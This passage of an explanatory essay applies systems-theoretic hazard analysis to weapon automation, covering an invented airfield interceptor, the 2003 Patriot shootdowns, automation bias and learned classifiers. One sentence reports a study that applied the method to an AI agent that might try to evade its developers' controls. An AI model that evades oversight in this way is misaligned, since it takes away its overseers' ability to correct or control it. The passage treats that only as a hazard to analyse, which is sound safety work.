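No component breaks in any of these scenarios, and the first two involve a human command. With the old tracks, the computer's check for a real threat has stopped working without anyone noticing, so safety depends on the operator not making a mistake. *Engineering a Safer World* recommends correcting the software, because a warning to operators not to switch off all three criteria would eventually fail. In the testing scenario, the operator gives the right command for a test, but the hardware that receives it has changed.

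### Effort and results

Pereira and colleagues report that the assessment gave managers a sound basis for deciding which risks to accept and helped them plan remedies for the rest. Leveson says two people did the work in five months and found so many scenarios for inadvertent launch that deployment and testing had to be delayed by six months. However, she developed the method, and the 2006 paper gives no figures to compare with hers. Her textbook mentions "several previously unknown scenarios", so it is unclear how much of the delay came from new discoveries and how much from known problems that nobody had yet fixed.

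The paper does not include the real control structure or any specific findings about the real system. It also omits the number of scenarios, their severity, and how many the agency corrected before deployment. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the analysts found faults that would probably have caused a launch or unlikely ones that were easy to fix.

It is also hard to tell how much STPA itself contributed. *Engineering a Safer World* reports that the scenarios had escaped both previous analyses and extensive studies of the individual components. Studies of single components would be expected to miss faults in the connections between them, and a fault tree for the whole system might have caught some of these faults. The textbook describes a more direct comparison, on an unmanned Japanese spacecraft that carries cargo to the International Space Station and that engineers had already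 analysed with fault trees to NASA's standards. STPA found every cause in the fault trees and others involving software and human error, but engineers from MIT, where Leveson works, took part in that comparison too.

Another advantage, according to Pereira and colleagues, is that analysts know when they have finished. A fault tree can always be taken a level deeper, whereas their assessment was complete once they had examined every command. This helps in planning the work, but the analysis is only as complete as the diagram, because if an analyst leaves out a controller, its commands won't be examined.

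### STPA on the airfield interceptor

The whole method can be shown on the invented airfield, which has no secrets to protect. The losses are the same as before: harm to people who are not attacking, the destruction of a friendly or civil aircraft, and damage to the airfield. Two hazards have served until now, but the table below needs a third:

- H1: the interceptor is in flight towards an aircraft that is not a hostile drone.
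- H2: a hostile drone is over the airfield and no engagement is under way.
- H3: the interceptor, or wreckage from an interception, is falling towards people on the ground.

H3 came from analysing the abort command, since an interceptor that breaks off an engagement still falls back to Earth. Leveson and Thomas expect analysts to find new hazards in later steps and advise them to revise the list when they do.

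The base commander, at the top of the control structure, sets the rules for opening fire, trains the supervisors and receives their reports. The supervisor sees the radar track, the camera picture and the classifier's label, and sends the launch software commands to authorise, abort and change mode. The launch software sends the interceptor the launch command, course corrections and any abort, and the interceptor reports its position. An operations office schedules the airfield's own flights and reports to the commander.

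The supervisor may not hear of a survey flight because, in the diagram so far, no line runs from the operations office to the supervisor. The diagram also shows that the classifier has no label for "unknown", so it must classify even a blur as something specific. *Engineering a Safer World* deals with the same problem in a simpler machine, a high-voltage source behind a door. The rule for cutting the power has to cover both an open door and a door whose position the controller cannot determine.

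The next step is to take each of the supervisor's commands and find the circumstances in which it would create a hazard.

| Command | Withheld | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or in force too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorise | A hostile drone is about to cross the airfield (H2) | The object is not a hostile drone (H1), or people are under the point of impact (H3) | Too late: the drone is already overhead (H2) | The authorisation stays in force after its track has passed to a friendly aircraft (H1) |
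| Abort | The interceptor is flying towards a friendly aircraft (H1) | The target is a hostile drone (H2), or the interceptor would come down among people (H3) | Too late: less than 2 seconds before impact (H1). Out of order: before launch, when the software discards it (H1) | Not applicable to a single command |
| Change mode | The launcher stays in standby as a hostile drone approaches (H2) | To armed, with only friendly aircraft in the air (H1), or to standby, with a hostile drone approaching (H2) | To armed, too late to meet a hostile drone (H2) | The launcher stays armed after the last hostile drone has gone (H1) |

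The table includes arming the launcher because one more mistake could then cause a launch. Neither arming the launcher nor "fire enable" launches anything by itself.

Every command can be hazardous both when the supervisor gives it and when the supervisor withholds it. For example, the table shows that aborting automatically whenever there is any doubt would protect friendly aircraft but endanger the airfield and anyone where the interceptor lands.

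### One entry followed to its constraints

The last entry for "authorise" is that the authorisation lasts too long. At the airfield the software chooses the moment of launch, so an authorisation stays in force until the software uses it, and the facts the supervisor relied on can change in the meantime. This entry is easy to overlook because an authorisation seems to be a single message with no duration, like "fire enable".

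Suppose the supervisor authorises an attack on a hostile drone that is still slightly out of range. A rescue helicopter passes close to the drone, and for a few seconds the radar tracks the two as one object. When they separate, the radar assigns the drone's track number to the helicopter. The software still has a valid authorisation for that track number, so it fires at the helicopter.

Working around the control loop gives several reasons why the authorisation might still be in force, and each leads to a safety constraint.

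| Loss scenario | Safety constraint |
|---|---|
| The supervisor does not notice the swap, because the track number on the screen has not changed. | The software must cancel an authorisation when its track merges with another, and must tell the supervisor. |
| The supervisor assumes that the authorisation lapsed when the drone stayed out of reach. | The screen must show every authorisation in force. |
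| The supervisor presses abort before launch, and the software discards the command because no interceptor is in flight. | The software must treat an abort before launch as a withdrawal of the authorisation. |
| The supervisor withdraws the authorisation and the two messages arrive in the wrong order. | Each message must carry a number, so that the software can tell which the supervisor sent last. |

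A time limit on the authorisation would add further protection. Suppose the radar cannot separate objects less than 100 metres apart, and the helicopter is 600 metres from the drone with the gap closing at 50 metres per second. Their tracks will merge in 10 seconds, so an authorisation limited to 8 seconds would expire before the tracks could swap. If the software had not launched by then, it would need a new authorisation, and the supervisor would check again. A hostile drone might reach the airfield during this delay. An 8-second limit would also be too long if the helicopter started closer, which is a reason to rely mainly on cancelling the authorisation when tracks merge and to keep the time limit as a backup.

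These constraints can weaken after the system enters service. Supervisors who tire of renewing authorisations may ask for a limit of 30 seconds, then 60. *Engineering a Safer World* recommends that analysts anticipate such drift, arrange audits of the assumptions behind each constraint, and repeat the relevant analysis before anyone changes the design. At the airfield, anyone proposing a 60-second limit would have to show that tracks could not merge in that time.

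The first two scenarios in the table begin with the supervisor believing something false. Analysts using STPA list unsafe commands the same way for a person and a program, but a person's commands are harder to explain because a program's rules are written down, while people change theirs with experience.

### Context tables

An analyst filling in the table of commands still has to think of the dangerous circumstances unaided. John Thomas, who later wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, developed a way to generate them. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) describes a hazardous control action by the controller, the command, whether the controller gives or withholds it, and the context. A context is a combination of values of the variables that safety depends on, and the analyst takes those variables from the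 hazards.

His example is the software that opens the doors of a train. Whether opening them is safe depends on three variables: whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, and whether the train is level with a platform. With two values each, these give eight contexts, which reduce to five rows because the platform does not matter when the train is moving or there is an emergency. A computer can list every combination, and engineers then strike out the harmless ones, which is easier than thinking up the harmful ones.

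For "authorise" at the airfield, H1 and H2 give one variable, whether the object is a hostile drone. H3 gives another, whether anyone is under the point of impact. The table assumes that the object is about to cross the airfield.

| Object | People under the point of impact | Does authorising create a hazard? | Does refusing create a hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a hostile drone | Doesn't matter | Yes (H1) | No |
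| Hostile drone | No | No | Yes (H2) |
| Hostile drone | Yes | Yes (H3) | Yes (H2) |

The rules follow directly from the table. The controller must not authorise where authorising creates a hazard, and must authorise where refusing creates one. In the last row both choices create a hazard, so no rule can satisfy both requirements. Thomas treats such a conflict as a flaw in the design or the requirements, which a computer can detect but engineers have to resolve. His example is a fire on a moving train, where opening the doors could throw passengers out and keeping them shut could trap them. One solution is to let passengers walk through to the next carriage. Engineers could similarly place the airfield's launcher so that interceptions happen over empty ground. If that is impossible, someone has to decide which loss to risk.

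A context table contains only the variables that appear in the hazards. Before H3 was added, this table would have had two rows and would have listed an interception above a crowded car park as safe.

### A test for reserving a decision

Thomas makes a point about software that also bears on human command. If a controller does not know the value of a variable on which safety depends, nobody can design it to give safe commands. He was writing requirements for programs and did not go on to discuss which decisions people should keep. A test can nevertheless be inferred from his method, though no one has tried it on a real weapon in the works discussed here. A decision is a candidate for reservation to a human when two conditions hold:

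1. The variable that separates safe contexts from unsafe ones is one the machine cannot observe or is not authorised to judge.
2. A person can observe or judge that variable in time.

The decision to authorise an attack on a drone of the survey team's model can pass. It depends on who owns the drone. The camera cannot show this, because both sides fly the same model, but the operations office knows whether the survey team is flying. If the radar picks up the drone 90 seconds before it reaches the airfield and the interceptor needs 12 seconds, the supervisor has 78 seconds to decide, which is enough for a 30-second telephone call to the operations office. A design that reserves a decision for a person must also give that person the means to make it. In the original design the supervisor had no link to the operations office, so the decision would have failed the second condition even though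 the software had to wait for a human.

Suppose the interceptor is chasing a hostile drone, and a friendly aircraft crosses its path 4 seconds before impact. The decision is whether to break off, and the variable is the distance between the interceptor and the friendly aircraft. The radar measures this distance, and the software can act on it at once. The supervisor sees the aircraft 1 second late, an abort command takes another second to travel, and it must arrive 2 seconds before impact. That leaves the supervisor no time to think. The decision fails both conditions, so the software should make it. A person can still set the minimum distance in advance, when there is time to consider how much protection the airfield would give up.

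There are also decisions that neither the software nor the supervisor can make safely. If the radar first detects the unidentified drone when it is 30 seconds away, only 18 seconds remain before launch, which is too little time for the supervisor to find out by telephone who owns it. The software cannot identify the owner either, so a human in charge would also be guessing. The airfield would do better to detect drones earlier, fit its own drones with a radio identifier, or have the commander decide in advance what to do about drones that nobody can identify.

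The test shows whether a person could get the information, but trials are needed to show whether a tired supervisor under attack would use it well. The test's results can also change with the equipment. If the airfield fed its flight schedule into the launch software, the software would have data on every planned survey flight, and there would be a case for asking the supervisor only about unscheduled flights. An engineer may regard this as progress, but someone who believes that a human should decide whenever a weapon might kill would object that the decision should not depend on who has the better information.

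### Who chooses the losses

STPA cannot settle that objection, because the analysis begins after people have chosen what they want to prevent. Leveson and Thomas leave that choice to the stakeholders, such as users, producers, customers and operators. The list may come from management, customers or government regulations, and may include damage to a reputation or the failure of a mission. People living under a weapon's flight path belong to none of these stakeholder groups, and unless somebody speaks for them, their deaths might appear on the list only as a legal or political problem.

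A moral requirement for human decision therefore has to be added to the analysis as a premise. Those who hold it could add a loss to the airfield's list, "a person dies in an attack that no human decided on". The corresponding hazard would be an interceptor in flight towards a crewed aircraft that no human had selected, and the constraint would forbid the software to launch at a crewed aircraft on its own. The context table would need a variable for whether a human had made the decision, and better cameras or classifiers could not change its value. Analysts could then use STPA to find ways the constraint might fail, such as an authorisation passing from one track to another, but not to show that the premise was right. Others might add deaths that a faster automatic response would have prevented, and in some contexts the two losses would require opposite commands.

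Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, would exclude AI from the systems that command nuclear weapons because she sees no present or foreseeable way to establish that it is trustworthy enough. Sufficient evidence of safety would answer this engineering objection, but not the view that a machine should never make such decisions, however reliable it is.

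## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot is a ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado bomber and a US Navy F/A-18 fighter, killing all three men aboard the two aircraft. The findings of several official inquiries make it possible to piece together what the Patriot crews saw and believed, and what could have prevented the shootdowns.

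A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station with a small crew, and several launchers, and it reports to a battalion command post. Hawley (2017) describes its two operating modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Under the Pentagon's current definitions, the battery is a semi-autonomous weapon in semi-automatic mode and an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in automatic mode.

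John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. An engineer at the main contractor told him that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for defending against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and misidentification is more likely. The Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode, but reversed that policy during the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a crew to manage each step of an engagement by hand.

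### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. The main public account of its loss is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry.

The crew of a nearby Patriot battery were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, and the object was coming straight at them. They checked it with identification friend or foe (IFF), which queries an aircraft by radio and treats a valid coded reply as a sign that it is friendly. They got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

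The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight profile and its failure to reply to identification signals. The criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards its base. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the crew had good reason not to wait, because they believed a missile was aimed at their radar.

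The Tornado's IFF was not responding because of a fault, most likely in its power supply. Ground staff had tested the encrypted form, Mode 4, before the engines started, and it had worked. Some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning, so the airmen did not know their IFF had failed. The RAF had a procedure for returning without IFF, but only a crew who knew about the fault could have followed it.

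The battery also had no codes for Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, but it found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during the mission, so Mode 1 might have failed too. If the two modes depended on one power supply, its failure would have been a common cause that disabled both. An analyst could easily miss this by drawing the modes as separate safeguards in a fault tree.

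The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and they had no data link showing the wider air picture. The board thought a better picture would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. An operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of air defence, but the rules of engagement let a battery fire in self-defence on its own authority.

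The board listed eight contributory factors, including flight routes planned without regard to where the Patriots were. In a much shorter announcement, US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, the part of the IFF that replies, and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The two accounts are compatible but suggest different remedies. Repairing the transponder would have saved this aircraft, but narrower criteria would also protect other aircraft whose transponders fail.

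The decision to fire depended on whose aircraft it was. The software could not infer this from the lack of a response, and the crew, who had the authority to decide, could hardly have obtained the information from elsewhere by radio relay in a minute.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Hawley writes that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone returned it to "ready". The standby setting acted as an interlock, so a false classification alone could no longer cause a launch.

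On 2 April, two F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. In Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion command post, meaning only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a type that switches on its own seeker as it nears its target. Since there was no ballistic missile, the seeker found Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 instead.

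Central Command's account differs from Hawley's on two points. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the command said in its summary that two batteries and the command centre all mistook the aircraft itself for a missile. It also said that the centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which sounds like a deliberate decision to fire. However, NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the same summary's description of an order that brought the battery "to launch status", which is closer to Hawley's account. Hawley had studied the incident for the Army, and he explains where the false track came from, which the command did not do in its summary. His account is more convincing, though it rests largely on his word.

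The difference affects how such a shootdown could be prevented. If the batteries misclassified the F/A-18, better classification or a working IFF might have saved it. If they were following a false track, nobody assessed the aircraft, and a friendly reply from it would have helped only if the system had connected the reply with that track.

In both versions, agreement between the batteries made things worse. Central Command found that the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. The second report would have justified more confidence if it was independent of the first, but not if the same interference reached both radars and caused the same error.

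### Where the control loops failed

| Part of the loop | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Process model | The crew believed that a missile was attacking their radar. | The tactical director believed that a missile was coming and that "ready" would not launch anything. |
| Feedback | The crew got no IFF reply and had no wide air picture. | Two batteries reported the same threat, and nothing exposed the track as false in time. |
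| Command | The crew fired, as their rules allowed. | The director ordered the launchers to ready. |
| Mode | Operation was largely automatic, though the crew had a minute to decide. | Automatic mode turned the order to prepare into permission to fire. |
| Training | The Army had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. | The same training applied, with the standby rule added days earlier. |

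The flaw in the standby rule becomes clear only when someone examines the commands around it. An analyst using STPA would ask when giving the command "bring launchers to ready" creates a hazard. One answer is when the batteries are in automatic mode and a false track is present. A suitable safety constraint would be that returning a launcher to ready must never release a missile by itself, so that each engagement still needs its own authorisation. Another would be to show the batteries' mode next to the control for the order.

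Once the missile was in the air, only an abort could have saved the F/A-18. An Army board found that the tactical director had enough evidence to end the engagement and recommended a reprimand because he had not done so. Hawley calls this hindsight. The director had not intended to fire, and the board was blaming him for failing to cancel a decision he did not know he had made. According to Central Command, the military disciplined nobody.

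### Automation bias and vigilance

Psychologists distinguish two weaknesses in people who supervise machines. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without looking for evidence against it, or to discount such evidence. Loss of vigilance is the decline in the ability to notice rare signals during a long watch. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the second problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

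Experiments have measured both how attention lapses during long monitoring and how people over-rely on automated aids. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer moving around a dial for two hours and report the occasional double-length jump. They missed about 15 percent of the jumps in the first half hour and more than 25 percent in each half hour after that. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simple flight simulator with accurate gauges. Some had a computer aid that pointed out events but occasionally failed. When the aid missed an event, students who had it noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

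These volunteers were not soldiers, and their lives did not depend on their answers. The experiments also match the shootdowns less closely than they seem to. The Patriot crews did not miss a signal, so a loss of vigilance in Mackworth's sense cannot explain their actions. The crew that shot down the Tornado also had no accurate gauge to check the computer against. They sought more evidence by sending an IFF query, and the lack of a reply supported the computer's wrong answer. Automation bias probably mattered more in the preceding years, when the Army decided how far its crews should question the machine.

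Hawley blames that policy. After the Gulf War, the Army used less experienced crews and trained them less. Training consisted largely of what the Army's own board later called "rote drills", and crews learned to trust the system without question. The British board also found that the crew had practised against generic threats but not on recognising false alarms. Hawley had warned of such problems in a 1992 paper, and an Army investigator later told him that it had predicted everything that happened. He therefore has a stake in this explanation, but the British board did not, and it reached similar conclusions about training.

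The system had earned much of this trust. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success. But two of the Patriot crews' 11 engagements, nearly one in five, wrongly hit friendly aircraft. The error rate looks much lower, roughly one in 20,000, when the two shootdowns are compared with the about 41,000 sorties that coalition aircraft flew in the same 30 days.

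When friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, a noticeable share of alarms will be false even if the system very rarely mistakes an aircraft for a missile. Crews need to know that share, which the system's overall accuracy does not show. Their training had taught them to expect heavy missile attacks, in which most alarms would have been real.

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control. Hawley is more doubtful because he thinks people are very bad at supervising automation for long periods. He thinks a poorly trained crew adds so little control that the system is in effect fully automatic. He would still keep the automatic mode, which he thinks crews may need when many missiles arrive at once. He recommends longer training with difficult cases, and units that learn through experience when to trust the system. By 2017 the Army was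 teaching crews how to question a classification, but it had not lengthened the training much. Similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

Giving the Patriot operators more control would not have helped the Tornado crew much unless the operators also had more information. With an extra button to confirm the launch, they would have had to repeat their judgement using the same symbol and the same lack of an IFF reply. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry called for better remedies: a radio check of every aircraft's IFF after take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

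### Does a human limit the damage?

Human authorisation may be useful even if people are not good at spotting errors. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, points out that a person who makes a mistake can notice the result and stop, whereas a machine with a flaw will repeat it. He defines a system's "damage potential" as the harm it could do before someone corrects it, which depends on how dangerous the task is and how long correction takes. A semi-autonomous weapon waits for approval after each engagement, but an autonomous one might continue until it runs out of ammunition, and every other weapon with the same software might be doing the same.

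Suppose the invented airfield's survey team flies six drones of the model that the classifier lists as hostile. In a fully automatic mode, the software launches an interceptor every 5 seconds. The first drone falls after 12 seconds, and the supervisor takes another 8 seconds to understand what has happened and stop the launches. By then the software has launched four interceptors. An abort command takes 1 second to reach an interceptor and must arrive at least 2 seconds before impact, so the supervisor can save only the fourth drone, and the airfield loses the first three.

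If the software instead waits for approval before each launch, and the supervisor waits to see the result of each shot, the airfield loses one drone. But a supervisor under attack might not wait, and if they approved a launch every 5 seconds, the airfield would lose three drones, as many as in automatic mode. Human authorisation therefore limits the damage only if the supervisor learns something between engagements.

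The events of 2003 partly support Scharre's argument. People noticed the first loss and changed how they operated the system. After the second, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without permission, even in self-defence, and Patriot launched nothing more in the campaign. A flaw that affected dozens of batteries led to the loss of two aircraft, far fewer than in the mass friendly fire that Scharre fears from autonomous weapons. The number of false tracks that crews refused to engage would be stronger evidence, since losses alone do not show how often a human prevented one.

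But the correction after the Tornado took a form that made the second accident possible. Commanders made it over several days, too slowly to help a crew facing a single target. Scharre's argument applies to preventing the fifth or fiftieth wrongful engagement, not to saving the airmen in the first aircraft. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, and the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it. Nobody was hurt. The pilot had full control of his weapon and still made the same kind of mistake as the Patriot crews.

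Stopping Patriot to protect aircraft also created a risk for people on the ground. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask a higher headquarters for permission, so the new rule largely took the system out of the war. Fortunately, according to Hawley, no more ballistic missiles came. If they had, people on the ground might have died.

### Normal accidents

*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), is less optimistic about human safeguards. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that operators cannot see, and tight coupling leaves no slack between those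 parts, so a problem spreads before anyone can work out what is happening.

On this view, adding safeguards can cause accidents, because each safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest of the system, and people may take more risks when they believe it protects them. UNIDIR applies this argument to the human in the loop, whom some diplomats have treated as a backup for the machine. UNIDIR expects this backup to be unreliable when three conditions hold at once: the machine acts without an immediate instruction, its operators misunderstand how it works in some situations, and it gives them weak feedback about what it will do next.

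The F/A-18 shootdown, as Hawley describes it, meets all three conditions. The launcher fired without a specific order to fire, the tactical director misunderstood what "ready" would do, and the system gave him no effective warning. The shootdown is also an unusually clear example of Perrow's theory, because the standby rule was a new safeguard that interacted with an old mode.

The Tornado shootdown fits the idea of a normal accident less well. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide, and most of the contributory factors were ordinary and visible beforehand. Mode 4 IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Anyone with access to the classification criteria could have compared them with the flight profile of a descending aircraft. Calling such an accident inevitable might excuse people who could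 have prevented it. Hawley calls both losses normal accidents, but he also says that specialists can predict what kinds of error will occur, though not when. If so, designers can work to prevent those errors.

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) places the problem earlier, in how the Pentagon buys software. Contractors often follow a "waterfall" process, fixing the requirements first and testing with real operators only when the design is nearly complete and it is too late to change much. Ding traces the Patriot's weaknesses back at least to a 1985 modernisation contract, under which its developers met their performance targets but left crews to cope with the difficulty of identifying friendly aircraft.

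He finds the same pattern in 1988, when the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. One reconstruction suggests that the ship's computer gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing. When the crew asked about the old number, they may have received the Navy aircraft's altitude. A simple alert about the change might have prevented the confusion. The case is much like that of the rescue helicopter at the invented airfield, which is given a hostile drone's track number.

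Ding's explanation accounts well for the broad criteria and the confusing automatic mode, but not for why the battery's communications equipment was still in transit or why nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. A lack of feedback from people who knew the system was only part of the problem. Hawley had warned system and training developers in 1992 without effect, so someone with the authority to act on the warning was also needed.

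### When the classifier learns its own rules

In 2003 the Patriot classified targets by criteria that people had written, so after the accident the British board could say which criteria were too broad and how to narrow them. For a learned classifier, engineers instead supply many labelled examples, and a training program adjusts millions of internal numbers until the classifier's answers match the labels. No single line in the classifier describes an anti-radiation missile, so investigators could not trace an error to a written criterion.

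As a result, according to UNIDIR, even the people who run such a system do not fully understand the logic it has learned, and engineers cannot prove how it will behave in every case. A trained classifier normally gives the same label to the same picture every time, so UNIDIR's further claim that these systems are hard to predict because they are random needs qualifying. The difficulty is knowing which pictures the classifier will get wrong.

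Testing helps, but measuring rare errors requires very large tests. To show with 95 percent confidence that a classifier mistakes fewer than one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile, engineers would need about 60,000 flights with no such mistake. That is more than the coalition flew in the 30-day campaign. If they retrained the classifier to correct one error, they could not assume that its other answers had stayed the same, so in principle they would have to repeat the test.

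Five students at the US Naval Postgraduate School studied these problems for air and missile defence in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021). They examined AI aids that advise a crew during an engagement. They divided an engagement into four stages: sensing the target, communicating the information, engaging, and assessing whether the target has been destroyed. They listed safety concerns for each stage, then drew trees of possible failures for three scenarios.

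| Scenario | Source of failure |
|---|---|
| Defence against ballistic missiles | The crew do not trust the AI enough. |
| A ship defending itself | The training data are faulty, out of date or irrelevant. |
| Defence of a wide area | The AI's advice is biased towards either strategic or regional priorities. |

The usual concern is that people will trust software too much, as the Patriot crews did. In the missile-defence scenario, people instead ignore good advice and let a missile through. A designer who responded to the 2003 shootdowns only by making crews more suspicious could cause this second kind of loss. The ship scenario has trees for both an enemy attack that gets through and an attack on someone who is not hostile, and bad training data can lead to either. Cruz and colleagues also describe a failure in which two AI aids disagree and the system chooses the wrong action. Human operators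 might not know about the disagreement.

The team ranked the failures using a risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They rated each failure as a low, moderate or high risk and matched it with measures to reduce it. They assigned these measures to the phases of a weapon's life, from first concept through development and production to service, and recommended that developers deal with reliability and safety long before a crew depends on the system. This would address Ding's complaint about late testing. The ratings are less reliable, because the framework was written for information security and privacy, and because any estimate of how often an AI aid will fail in battle is mostly judgement until someone has used it there.

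STPA does not need such estimates, but its control structure has to include the people who make the classifier. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied the method to systems with learned parts, mostly vehicles, ships and robots. Only two modelled the development process as well as the system in operation. This is a serious gap, because training pictures collected a year earlier may cause a wrong label.

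Qi and colleagues propose an extension of STPA called DeepSTPA. It adds control loops for preparing the data and for training, evaluating and deploying the model, and it also covers the model's individual layers. They compared it with an earlier STPA analysis of automatic emergency braking in cars and modelled more control actions, which gives analysts more places to look for causes. However, modelling more control actions does not prove that they found more real dangers, and braking for an obstacle is simpler than deciding whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile.

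More recent work has extended STPA to general-purpose AI. In 2025 Simon Mylius applied it to a published safety plan for an AI agent that might try to evade its developers' controls. He found that the method could identify causes that less structured methods might miss, and he suggested that language models could do part of the analysis. He tested it on only one written scenario, so we don't yet know how well it would work on a deployed system.

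At the invented airfield, the extended analysis would add a data team above the classifier in the control structure. One of the team's commands is "install the retrained classifier", and the analyst would ask when that command creates a hazard. Suppose the team retrains the classifier after a night attack, using hundreds of new pictures of hostile drones in the dark but none of friendly aircraft. The new version may learn to associate darkness with hostility. It could score better than the old one on the team's tests, which use the same pictures, and then label a rescue helicopter hostile on the first night the classifier is in service.

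The supervisor would have trouble catching this. They would have learned when to trust the classifier from months of correct labels by the old version, and that experience might no longer apply after an update, even though the screen looked the same. One safety constraint would require the team to test each new version on friendly aircraft in every condition in which the airfield uses it. Another would require the team to tell the supervisor what had changed and to keep the launcher in standby at night until the tests were complete.

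## One operator supervising several drones

So far, the supervisor at the invented airfield has watched one interceptor. Armed forces would like one person to supervise a group of unmanned aircraft, which is possible only if software does most of the flying and much of the planning. *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) uses STPA to look for the dangers of this arrangement. Leveson was one of the four authors, and the US Army funded the work.

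The analysis covers a general model that could fit many fleets. In it, the operator tells the software what the mission should achieve. The software draws up a plan, which the military calls a course of action, and the operator approves or rejects it.

| Controller | Responsibilities | Commands it sends down | Feedback it sends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | State the aim of the mission and make sure the system's actions serve it | Mission intent, approve plan, deny plan | None in the model |
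| Fleet controller (software) | Monitor the operator's inputs, the aircraft, the surroundings and the mission; coordinate the aircraft; pass on approved plans | Mission tasks | Proposed plan, health and status of the fleet |
| Flight controller (software on each aircraft) | Steer the aircraft, run its mission equipment and carry out its tasks | Commands to engines, control surfaces and equipment | Health and status of the aircraft |

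In this diagram, all feedback reaches the operator through the fleet controller, which also writes the plans. If the fleet controller's assessment of the situation is wrong, its plan and its status report may contain the same mistake, and the operator has little else to check them against. The operator also has no separate command for recalling an approved plan.

Johnson and colleagues do not say whether the aircraft are armed. If they are, one press of "approve" could select and authorise several engagements at once. The weapon would still be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition if the plan named each target, but probably not if the software could choose new targets after approval.

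### Approving a plan too late

The analysts list three losses: the mission, a life or permanent disabling injury, and damage to the aircraft or equipment. Their example hazards are a fleet that does not complete its mission, an aircraft that suffers structural damage, and aircraft that fly too close together or too far apart. For the "approve" command they give three unsafe control actions, each of which could lead to all three hazards:

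- The operator withholds approval from a plan that meets the flight or mission objectives.
- The operator approves a plan that does not meet them.
- The operator approves a plan so late that it no longer meets them.

The paper leaves the fourth type of unsafe control action, wrong duration, blank because approval is a single message. Its entries are examples from a larger analysis, and it gives no total. An analyst adapting the list to armed drones would need at least one more entry, because a plan can meet every mission objective and still send a weapon towards civilians.

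The full analysis produced 130 loss scenarios. Johnson and colleagues describe three of them, all of which explain a late approval.

In the first, the fleet controller proposes a plan when there is no hurry, so the operator reasonably deals with something else first. Then the situation changes and the plan has to start soon, but nobody designed the system to alert the operator. The operator approves the plan, apparently in time, but it no longer works. The system is therefore required to alert the operator when a task becomes urgent. The designers still have to decide what form the alert should take and how to make urgent tasks look different from the rest.

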